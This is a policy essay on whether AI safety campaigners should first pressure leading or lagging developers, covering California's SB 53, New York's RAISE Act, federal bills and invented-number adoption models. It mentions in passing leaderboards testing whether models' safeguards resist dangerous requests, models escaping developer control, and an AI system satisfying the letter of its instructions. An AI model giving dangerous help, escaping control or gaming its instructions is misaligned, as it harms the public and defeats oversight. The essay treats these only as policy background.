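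Tests of the models themselves are also relevant to the dispute. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open models came out worst in a newer tracker that compares how models behave as autonomous agents. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ranks models by how well their safeguards hold up and includes a minimum standard based on defences that other developers already use. A company can't improve its result on such tests just by writing a longer policy, though it could still prepare for the particular tests it expects.

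Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D- instead of an F on safety frameworks, though neither has published one. They got the higher grade partly for endorsing general safety commitments, which a reviewer dismissed as "generic".

Another difficulty is that the institute campaigns for strict regulation of AI and also chooses the panel. Axios noted that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. If every indicator in that area counted equally, this one would make up less than 2% of the overall grade. But it gives any company with a bad grade an easy excuse to dismiss the rest, and the institute would lose very little by dropping it.

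A larger improvement would be to publish the same short list of yes-or-no questions beside the grades in every edition. The list could ask whether a developer has a public whistleblowing policy, whether it published its last safety report on the day of release, and whether it has weakened a promise since the previous edition. Changing the panel would hardly affect the answers, and a developer couldn't use better paperwork to hide a broken promise. Campaigners could also take a single "no" to the company and ask for a deadline to change it.

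## Turning a leader's practice into a rule for all developers

Rankings and campaigns only work on developers that mind being criticised, but a law binds the others too, because they risk a penalty if they don't comply. Once a leader has followed a safety practice for a year or two, campaigners can ask legislators to require it of every large developer, and can cite the leader's experience to answer the usual objection that the practice is unworkable. A leader-first campaign could therefore succeed even if no rival copied the leader voluntarily, provided that legislators pass the law and somebody enforces it.

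### Why a leader might want the law

Suppose a developer that tests for four extra weeks loses $40 million in delayed sales and another $60 million because customers switch to rivals that don't wait. A law that made every developer wait would save it the $60 million. A rival that doesn't already wait would lose $40 million under the same law, along with any customers it had been taking from the careful developer.

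On this reasoning, leaders should support laws that require what they already do and be much less supportive of laws that require more. But they may resist even a law that copies their own policy, because they could no longer change the policy whenever they liked.

Critics describe the same incentive as regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Spending $5 million on audits would take a tenth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million, but a negligible share of Google's. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies. California requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, set its minimum at $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

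### From company frameworks to three sets of rules

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required much more than companies were already doing. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, mandated yearly outside audits and let the state sue developers that failed to take reasonable care against catastrophes. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, although xAI had not yet published even a draft framework, so the owner of a lagging company won't necessarily fight a strict law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice.

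*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design their own safety practices and the government would check their claims about them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the report emphasised alignment with leading safety practices, and that the bill narrowed further before it passed. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make rules about the law's key definitions, but the final version only lets a state department recommend that the legislature change them.

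Most of the main duties in SB 53 had a precedent at one of the leading developers:

| Practice | Company precedent | What California now requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Safety report on a new model | OpenAI's report on GPT-4, March 2023 | Publish a transparency report by the day of release |
| Assessing models used inside the company | Parts of several frameworks | Send summaries to the state |
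| Channel for whistleblowers | OpenAI's published policy, October 2024 | Let employees report serious dangers anonymously |
| Reporting safety incidents | Little regular practice | Tell the state within 15 days |

SB 53 leaves each developer to set limits, in its own framework, on how dangerous its models may be. The state can penalise a developer for breaking those limits.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025, as expected from the $60 million example. OpenAI already had a framework too, but it lobbied against the bill, as did Meta. OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with the European code, or an agreement with a federal agency, in place of the state's own requirements. It may have worried less about this law than about having to follow fifty different state laws. In 2023 it had publicly called for governments to license powerful models,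 according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but a company gives up very little by supporting a strict law when no legislature is about to pass one.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, picked the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after its sponsors agreed to replace most of the text with California's, though New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI then both welcomed it. They already had to comply with California's law, so New York's added little to their costs.

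The European code of practice has the same basic structure. Each signatory writes a framework, sets thresholds for severe risks and reports on its models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral had not published a framework by June 2026, which is possible because signatories mainly send their documents to regulators. California's law is more useful to campaigners who want to compare developers, because it requires companies to publish their documents.

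### What the rules changed at xAI and Meta

xAI revised its framework just in time for SB 53, and Meta's now provides for the risk summaries and anonymous reports that California requires. But neither company had to accept a limit that it had not chosen itself.

The state also has no routine way to check whether a developer follows its framework. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough". Grok 4.5 fits the prediction, since it was the Midas Project that argued xAI had failed to publish the report the law requires.

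### Anthropic's two proposals for a federal law

Anthropic has made two rather different proposals to Congress, and they show how far a leader will go beyond its existing duties.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have had 72 hours to report such a danger. The bill shared some wording with SB 53 and would have overridden some state laws.

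Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because a developer could argue that a stolen model might take a year to cause any harm. Within four days of Politico's story, Anthropic had promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

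In November, Amodei asked for much more in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

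Sacks's charge fits the October draft better than the November plan. The draft would have given Anthropic a federal law close to what it already does and some protection from stricter state laws. The plan's waiting period would apply first to the company with the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic, giving its rivals time to catch up. Required testing could still favour big companies over small ones, depending on whom the law exempts.

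The October episode is also evidence that critics can change a leader's lobbying more easily than its models. Anthropic gave way within days, and changing a draft bill didn't delay any products. The critics may not deserve credit for the November plan, since Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September.

### The federal bills and the audit deadline

By the first week of December, Congress had three serious bills to consider, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

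| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy (House) | Schiff (Senate) | Trahan (House) |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main constraint | Safety standards that the government sets | A licence before each release | No binding federal safety standards |

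SAFE is the only one of these bills with sponsors from both parties. It would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, so the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No developer's voluntary framework is nearly that strict.

Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those provisions would apply from September 2028. SAFE is also still a discussion draft. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, but he would have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January.

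Meanwhile, the White House has been collecting promises. At a meeting with Trump on 29 September, technology executives agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord had no dates until December, when six companies accepted these, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

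- by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
- by 31 January, have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

Six companies have promised outside audits: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The promise therefore covers xAI and Meta, which reviewers were still asking in July to provide for such audits. California tried and failed to require audits in 2024, so this is an advance. But the promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, show it very little and still have kept its promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Future of Life Institute and other groups had already written to the Senate in September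 that audits must be mandatory and independent.

### Whether the law becomes a ceiling

A law based on what leaders do now could keep the whole industry at that level. The state laws are close to existing practice. California's governor vetoed a bill that went well beyond current practice, and New York's bill lost its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

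Defenders of SB 53 meant it as a starting point. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models.

A weak standard would become a lasting ceiling only if Congress adopted it and stopped states from going further. That looked quite possible in the summer. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the June draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement of its outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).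 Congress has not imposed a ceiling so far, though a later compromise could easily revive the risk.

Legislators also depend on leaders to work out how a practice would operate. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important parts of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. Requiring an audit that nobody knows how to carry out would mostly produce paperwork. A campaign that gets one developer to undergo a thorough audit and publish the method would therefore help legislators even if no rival followed.

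### Whether leaders fall back to the legal minimum

There is better evidence that developers have weakened their safety commitments. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and xAI's framework of June 2026 has no numerical limit on lying. SB 53 may have encouraged this, because a company risks a penalty for breaking a limit in its framework but none for leaving the limit out.

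However, competition explains at least as much of the retreat, since several developers had added competitor clauses before SB 53 became law. The leaders also still exceed the legal minimum in some areas. For example, Anthropic's Risk Reports go beyond what California requires it to publish. The clearest sign of the law's influence is the separate, thinner document that Anthropic wrote to comply with it, but this matters only if Anthropic later weakens its voluntary policy to match.

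Congress could remove the incentive to write vague frameworks by deciding what a framework must contain. The July version of FRONTIER gave a new official 180 days to write minimum requirements, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Licensed organisations would then judge whether each framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises this design for leaving technical details out of the law. A developer that deleted a numerical limit might then fail its review. Campaigners who have won a specific limit from one developer should therefore ask for it to be included in the minimum requirements, because a law that requires only "a framework" would let every other developer leave it out.

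## Comparing leader-first and laggard-first campaigns with numbers

A group that has chosen its demand can compare the two plans by multiplying a few guesses about each developer. The guesses will be rough, but the arithmetic shows which ones matter most, so the group knows what to find out before it spends its money.

### The procedure

1. List which developers already have the practice, going by what they do and not by what they call it.
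2. For each of the others, estimate the chance that it would concede this demand if the group pressed it.
3. For each developer that might concede, estimate the chance that each of its rivals would then match it without a campaign of their own.
4. Decide how the harm depends on who adopts. Each adopter might help equally, the practice might help only once everyone has it, or one developer might matter more than the rest.
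5. Compute the expected result for each possible first target.
6. Change the guesses one at a time and note which changes reverse the order.

The group has to repeat the first step for every demand, because the same developer can lead on one practice and lag on another. In July the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first in five of its six areas, but it put OpenAI first for risk assessment and praised Google DeepMind's watermarking.

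For the second step, a developer's record helps predict its response only to demands about as hard to meet as those it has faced before. Meta dropped its worst chatbot rules within days, but that is little help in predicting whether it would delay a model.

In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) modelled how the sponsor of a proposal can win over a group by persuading key members, whose support then sways the others. The sponsor does better when the members' interests are more alike. By that reasoning, Anthropic's experience with a practice should influence OpenAI, which wants many of the same business customers, more than Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising.

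### An illustrative case

The numbers in this example are invented. Developer A is a leader that cares about its reputation, C is a laggard that doesn't, and B falls between them. None of them has adopted the practice or would do so unprompted, and a campaign costs the same against any of them.

| Developer | Chance of conceding if pressed | Chance of matching A | Chance of matching C |
|---|---|---|---|
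| A | 0.7 | – | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | – |

The last column is high because A and B would be embarrassed to do less than the developer with the worst reputation. The example assumes the matches are independent.

If the group starts with A, it has a 0.7 chance of a concession, which then brings in 0.35 more adopters on average. If it starts with C, a concession is much less likely but brings in 1.5 more:

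Leader-first: 0.7 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.05) = 0.945 expected adopters

Laggard-first: 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.6) = 0.25 expected adopters

Now suppose that the practice is useless unless all three developers have it:

Leader-first: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0105

Laggard-first: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054

So leader-first is nearly four times as good if each adopter counts equally, and laggard-first is five times as good if only adoption by all three counts. In the second case, though, even laggard-first fails about 19 times in 20, so a group that needs every developer to adopt a practice has good reason to consider asking for a law instead.

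The group could also start with B. If A has a 0.6 chance of matching B and C has a 0.1 chance, pressing B gives 0.68 expected adopters and a 0.024 chance that all three adopt. This option ranks second on both measures, so it might suit a group that can't decide how the harm works.

### Which guesses matter

The next table gives the value at which the two plans would tie if the group changed one guess and kept the rest.

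| Guess | Value in the example | Tie if each adopter counts equally | Tie if only all three count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of conceding | 0.7 | 0.19 | None |
| B's chance of matching A | 0.3 | None | None |
| C's chance of matching A | 0.05 | None | 0.26 |
| C's chance of conceding | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

When only full adoption counts, the choice depends mostly on C. Leader-first draws level with laggard-first if C's chance of matching A reaches about 0.26, or if C's chance of conceding under direct pressure is only 0.02. Information about A or B would reverse the ranking only if it showed that A's chance of matching C was below about 0.18, or that B's was below about 0.12. Campaigners tend to know most about the developers that talk to them, so they may have to make a special effort to study C.

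The assumption that B and C respond independently also matters. Suppose the practice is equally likely to turn out cheap or expensive. If it is cheap, B has a 0.6 chance of matching A, and C has a 0.1 chance. If it is expensive, neither matches A. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.05, but leader-first's chance of reaching all three doubles to 0.021, because B and C now tend to match A in the same cases.

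Chains of matching help leader-first even more. In the simple calculation, rivals respond only to the company that the group pressed. In the independent cascade model, which *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026) uses for social networks, every new adopter gets one chance to convert each party that hasn't adopted, so if A converts B, B gets a chance to convert C. With the same guesses about B as before, leader-first's chance of reaching all three rises from 0.0105 to 0.045, and laggard-first's rises from 0.054 to 0.068. Laggard-first is still more likely to reach all three, but the gap shrinks by almost half.

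### How the harm depends on who adopts

Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished public goods by whether they depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, the smallest contribution or the largest. The first two categories apply to AI fairly well. The third needs changing, because the developer that matters most may be the one with the most capable model, whether or not its safeguards are the best.

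Misuse is the risk that comes closest to depending on the developer with the weakest safeguards, because someone refused by one chatbot can try another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

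The weakest developer on this measure may not have the worst reputation. FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the Claude and GPT models it tested resisted its attempts to get dangerous help, while Grok and Gemini did not. A group working on this problem might have to treat Google DeepMind as a second C, even though the Future of Life Institute ranks it third.

However, offenders don't always switch to the least protected model. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which take expertise and computing power to run. SecurityBrief UK cites a security company's report that criminals' preferences are shifting towards open models such as Qwen and Mistral, because safeguards on other models keep interrupting their work. Both reports could be true if skilled offenders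 are switching first.

The group can allow for this by supposing that a share w of the harm comes from offenders who always find the least protected developer, and the rest from offenders who stick with the chatbot they know. The first part falls only when all three developers adopt the practice, while each adopter removes a third of the second part. With the numbers in the example, leader-first is still better unless w is above 0.84, so misuse favours laggard-first only if offenders who are willing and able to switch cause the great majority of the harm.

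If they are, the list of developers has to include the ones that release open models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models it tested were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might then give defenders about half a year to prepare against a given level of hacking ability. That could help a good deal, but it is much less than "all three adopt" implies.

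Other harms, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of delusions, grow with the number of users. Each adopter reduces these harms whatever the others do, so the group should weight each developer by how many people use its models and how badly those models behave. Leader-first does well on this measure even if the laggard's models behave considerably worse. In the example, adoption by C would have to be worth almost twelve times as much as adoption by A or B for laggard-first to do better.

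Loss of control is harder to classify. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model it in two ways. In one, every developer has its own independent chance of causing a disaster, and the world is safe only if none of them does. If sᵢ is the chance that developer i does not cause a disaster, the overall chance of safety is

s₁ × s₂ × s₃

Suppose each of the three developers has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and adopting the practice halves that chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 27.1% with no adopters, 23.1% with one, 18.8% with two and 14.3% with three. Each adoption removes between 4 and 4.5 percentage points, so counting adopters equally is a good approximation and the leader-first campaign does better.

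In the other version, only the developer that wins the race to build the new technology can cause a disaster. If qᵢ is the chance that developer i wins, the overall chance of safety is

q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + q₃s₃

Each developer's adoption now matters in proportion to its chance of winning. If A and B are equally likely to win and the practice lowers the risk by the same amount at every developer, laggard-first is better only when C has more than an 85% chance of winning. That currently looks unlikely for a laggard. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen came in April from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Hacking ability is an imperfect guide to who will build the first model that could escape human control, but the companies near the front now are the obvious candidates.

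These calculations leave out how much performance a company loses by adopting the practice. In the model that Jensen and colleagues use, developers with similar capabilities cut corners on safety when safety greatly reduces performance. A demand that made A lose its lead could therefore make the race closer and more dangerous, even if A complied perfectly. This is a reason to begin with demands that would reduce the leader's performance only slightly, or to press several developers together for those that would reduce it more.

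The kind of harm can also change how likely developers are to match each other. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, showed that when safety depends on the weakest participant, nobody gains by making more effort than the participant who cares least. A would then have a reason to raise its effort when C does, but little reason to stay far ahead of C. When safety depends on total effort, the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride, so A's adoption could make B feel safer and do less.

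But developers also adopt practices to please customers, recruits and regulators, who are not in Varian's model. His result is most worrying for practices whose output rivals can use without adopting the practice themselves, such as publishing safety research. It is less worrying for a whistleblowing policy, which protects only the staff of the company that has one.

### When A and B already have the practice

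If A and B have already adopted the practice, the two plans no longer conflict, because pressing A or B for it gains nothing. Pressing C has a 0.1 chance of success on both measures, since C is the only one left to adopt and its adoption would complete the set.

C has presumably seen A and B adopt the practice and chosen not to match them, so 0.1 could be too high. But C can no longer call the practice unworkable, and a court or legislature can treat it as normal. The group should also check that A and B actually have the practice. By METR's count, all five big American developers already have a safety framework, so if the group demanded only "a framework", it would have none of them left to press. If it demanded a framework with measurable limits on risk, even the leaders seem to have work left to do, judging by the Future of Life Institute's recommendations.

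The choice is less clear when only A has the practice. Pressing B adds 0.44 expected adopters and pressing C adds 0.16, but C is still the better target if only full adoption counts (0.06 against 0.04). Public whistleblowing policies are roughly at this stage. OpenAI has one and Anthropic has a partial one, so the easiest useful target may be Google, which has already described its rules to the Future of Life Institute and would only have to publish them.

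### Three mixed plans

A group with enough money for a second campaign could press the leader and then the laggard. Suppose that A concedes and publishes what the practice cost, and that this raises the chance of C adopting it to 0.2 when the group turns to C. If C gives in, B has either matched A already or gets a second chance by matching C, which together come to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The chance of all three is then

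0.7 × 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.10

This is almost twice as good as pressing C alone. But if A's example makes no difference and C's chance stays at 0.1, the result is only 0.05, and the group has run two campaigns without improving its odds of getting everyone to adopt. It would still expect about one adopter instead of a quarter of one. The plan therefore depends on getting something from A that will influence C or the officials C has to obey. For a company like xAI, that probably means test results and cost figures that an attorney general could use.

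Threatening every developer at once takes more resources. If the group could press all three as hard as it can press one, it would expect 1.2 adopters even without matching, and a 0.028 chance that all three adopt. If spreading its effort halved each developer's chance of conceding, those figures would drop to 0.6 and 0.0035, which is worse than leader-first on both measures. A small group would do better to prepare one strong campaign, announce that it will target whichever developer refuses, and keep its promise to spare the rest.

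Recent protests have tried the all-at-once approach with little threat behind it. In March, Stop The AI Race (2026) organised a march to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, asking each chief executive to promise a pause if every other lab paused too. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of people outside Anthropic. Before the July march, Trazzi wrote that 13 groups would take the same kind of demand to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. His list did not include xAI, even though a refusal by xAI would release the other three from such a promise.

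Dividing the targets among several groups avoids spreading any one group too thinly. The Institute for Public Relations' *We Really Have to Hit Them Where It Hurts* summarises research that separates companies worried about their reputation from companies worried about formal legal penalties. A group with good contacts among researchers could negotiate with Anthropic while another with lawyers gathers evidence on xAI. Both could make progress at the same time, but the lawyers would have to start without the results of the Anthropic negotiations.

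The groups can also help each other at a single company. In the online experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, companies made higher offers to work with the cooperative activist when the confrontational one could do more harm. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. According to *The Radical Flank Revisited*, radical groups can make moderate ones look more reasonable, but having both can also weaken the whole movement.

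AI campaigners have already faced the second problem. PauseAI had split from the founders of Stop AI, who wanted to engage in civil disobedience. Yet Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) describes both groups facing questions after an attack on OpenAI's Sam Altman. Groups that divide the work should agree beforehand on which tactics they will all reject, and say so publicly. Even that may not protect the moderates if companies and reporters don't distinguish between the groups.

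### Signs of failure and when to switch

Problems with a leader-first campaign often appear in the wording of the concession, such as a promise that has no date or that lapses if competitors don't follow. It is also a bad sign when a rival copies the name of the practice but leaves out the part that costs money. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* warns that campaigns can easily reward companies for looking better instead of being better, and compares this to an AI system that satisfies the letter of its instructions.

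In a laggard-first campaign, the group should worry if the company only issues statements, or if criticism makes its product more popular with the customers it wants. News coverage is a poor measure of progress in either plan because it is easier to get for a fight with Elon Musk than for a change in testing procedures.

Silence is harder to interpret, but the group can decide in advance how much of it to tolerate. Suppose that if A is ever going to concede, there is an 80% chance that it will do so within six months. After six months without a concession, the chance that it will ever concede has fallen from 0.7 to

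(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.32

Continuing to press A is now worth about 0.43 expected adopters, compared with 0.68 from turning to B, so the group should switch unless it has private signs of progress. (If A's refusal has also convinced B that the campaign is weak, the gap will be smaller.)

The same rule reduces C's chance of conceding from 0.1 to 0.02. Even if only full adoption counts, pressing C is then barely better than starting again with A, which offers a much better chance of getting at least one adopter. The exception is a campaign tied to a court case or a new law. xAI finished one version of its framework two days before a California law took effect, so months of silence before a legal deadline are weak evidence that it will refuse.

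Once A has conceded, the group needs a separate deadline for A's rivals to match it. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken anywhere from less than a month to more than a year to follow each other on the practices that did spread, so a few months without a match don't prove that matching has failed. The group can press B while it waits. In the example, B is more likely to concede to a campaign than to match A unprompted, so a group with money left should start that campaign as soon as A has published its results.
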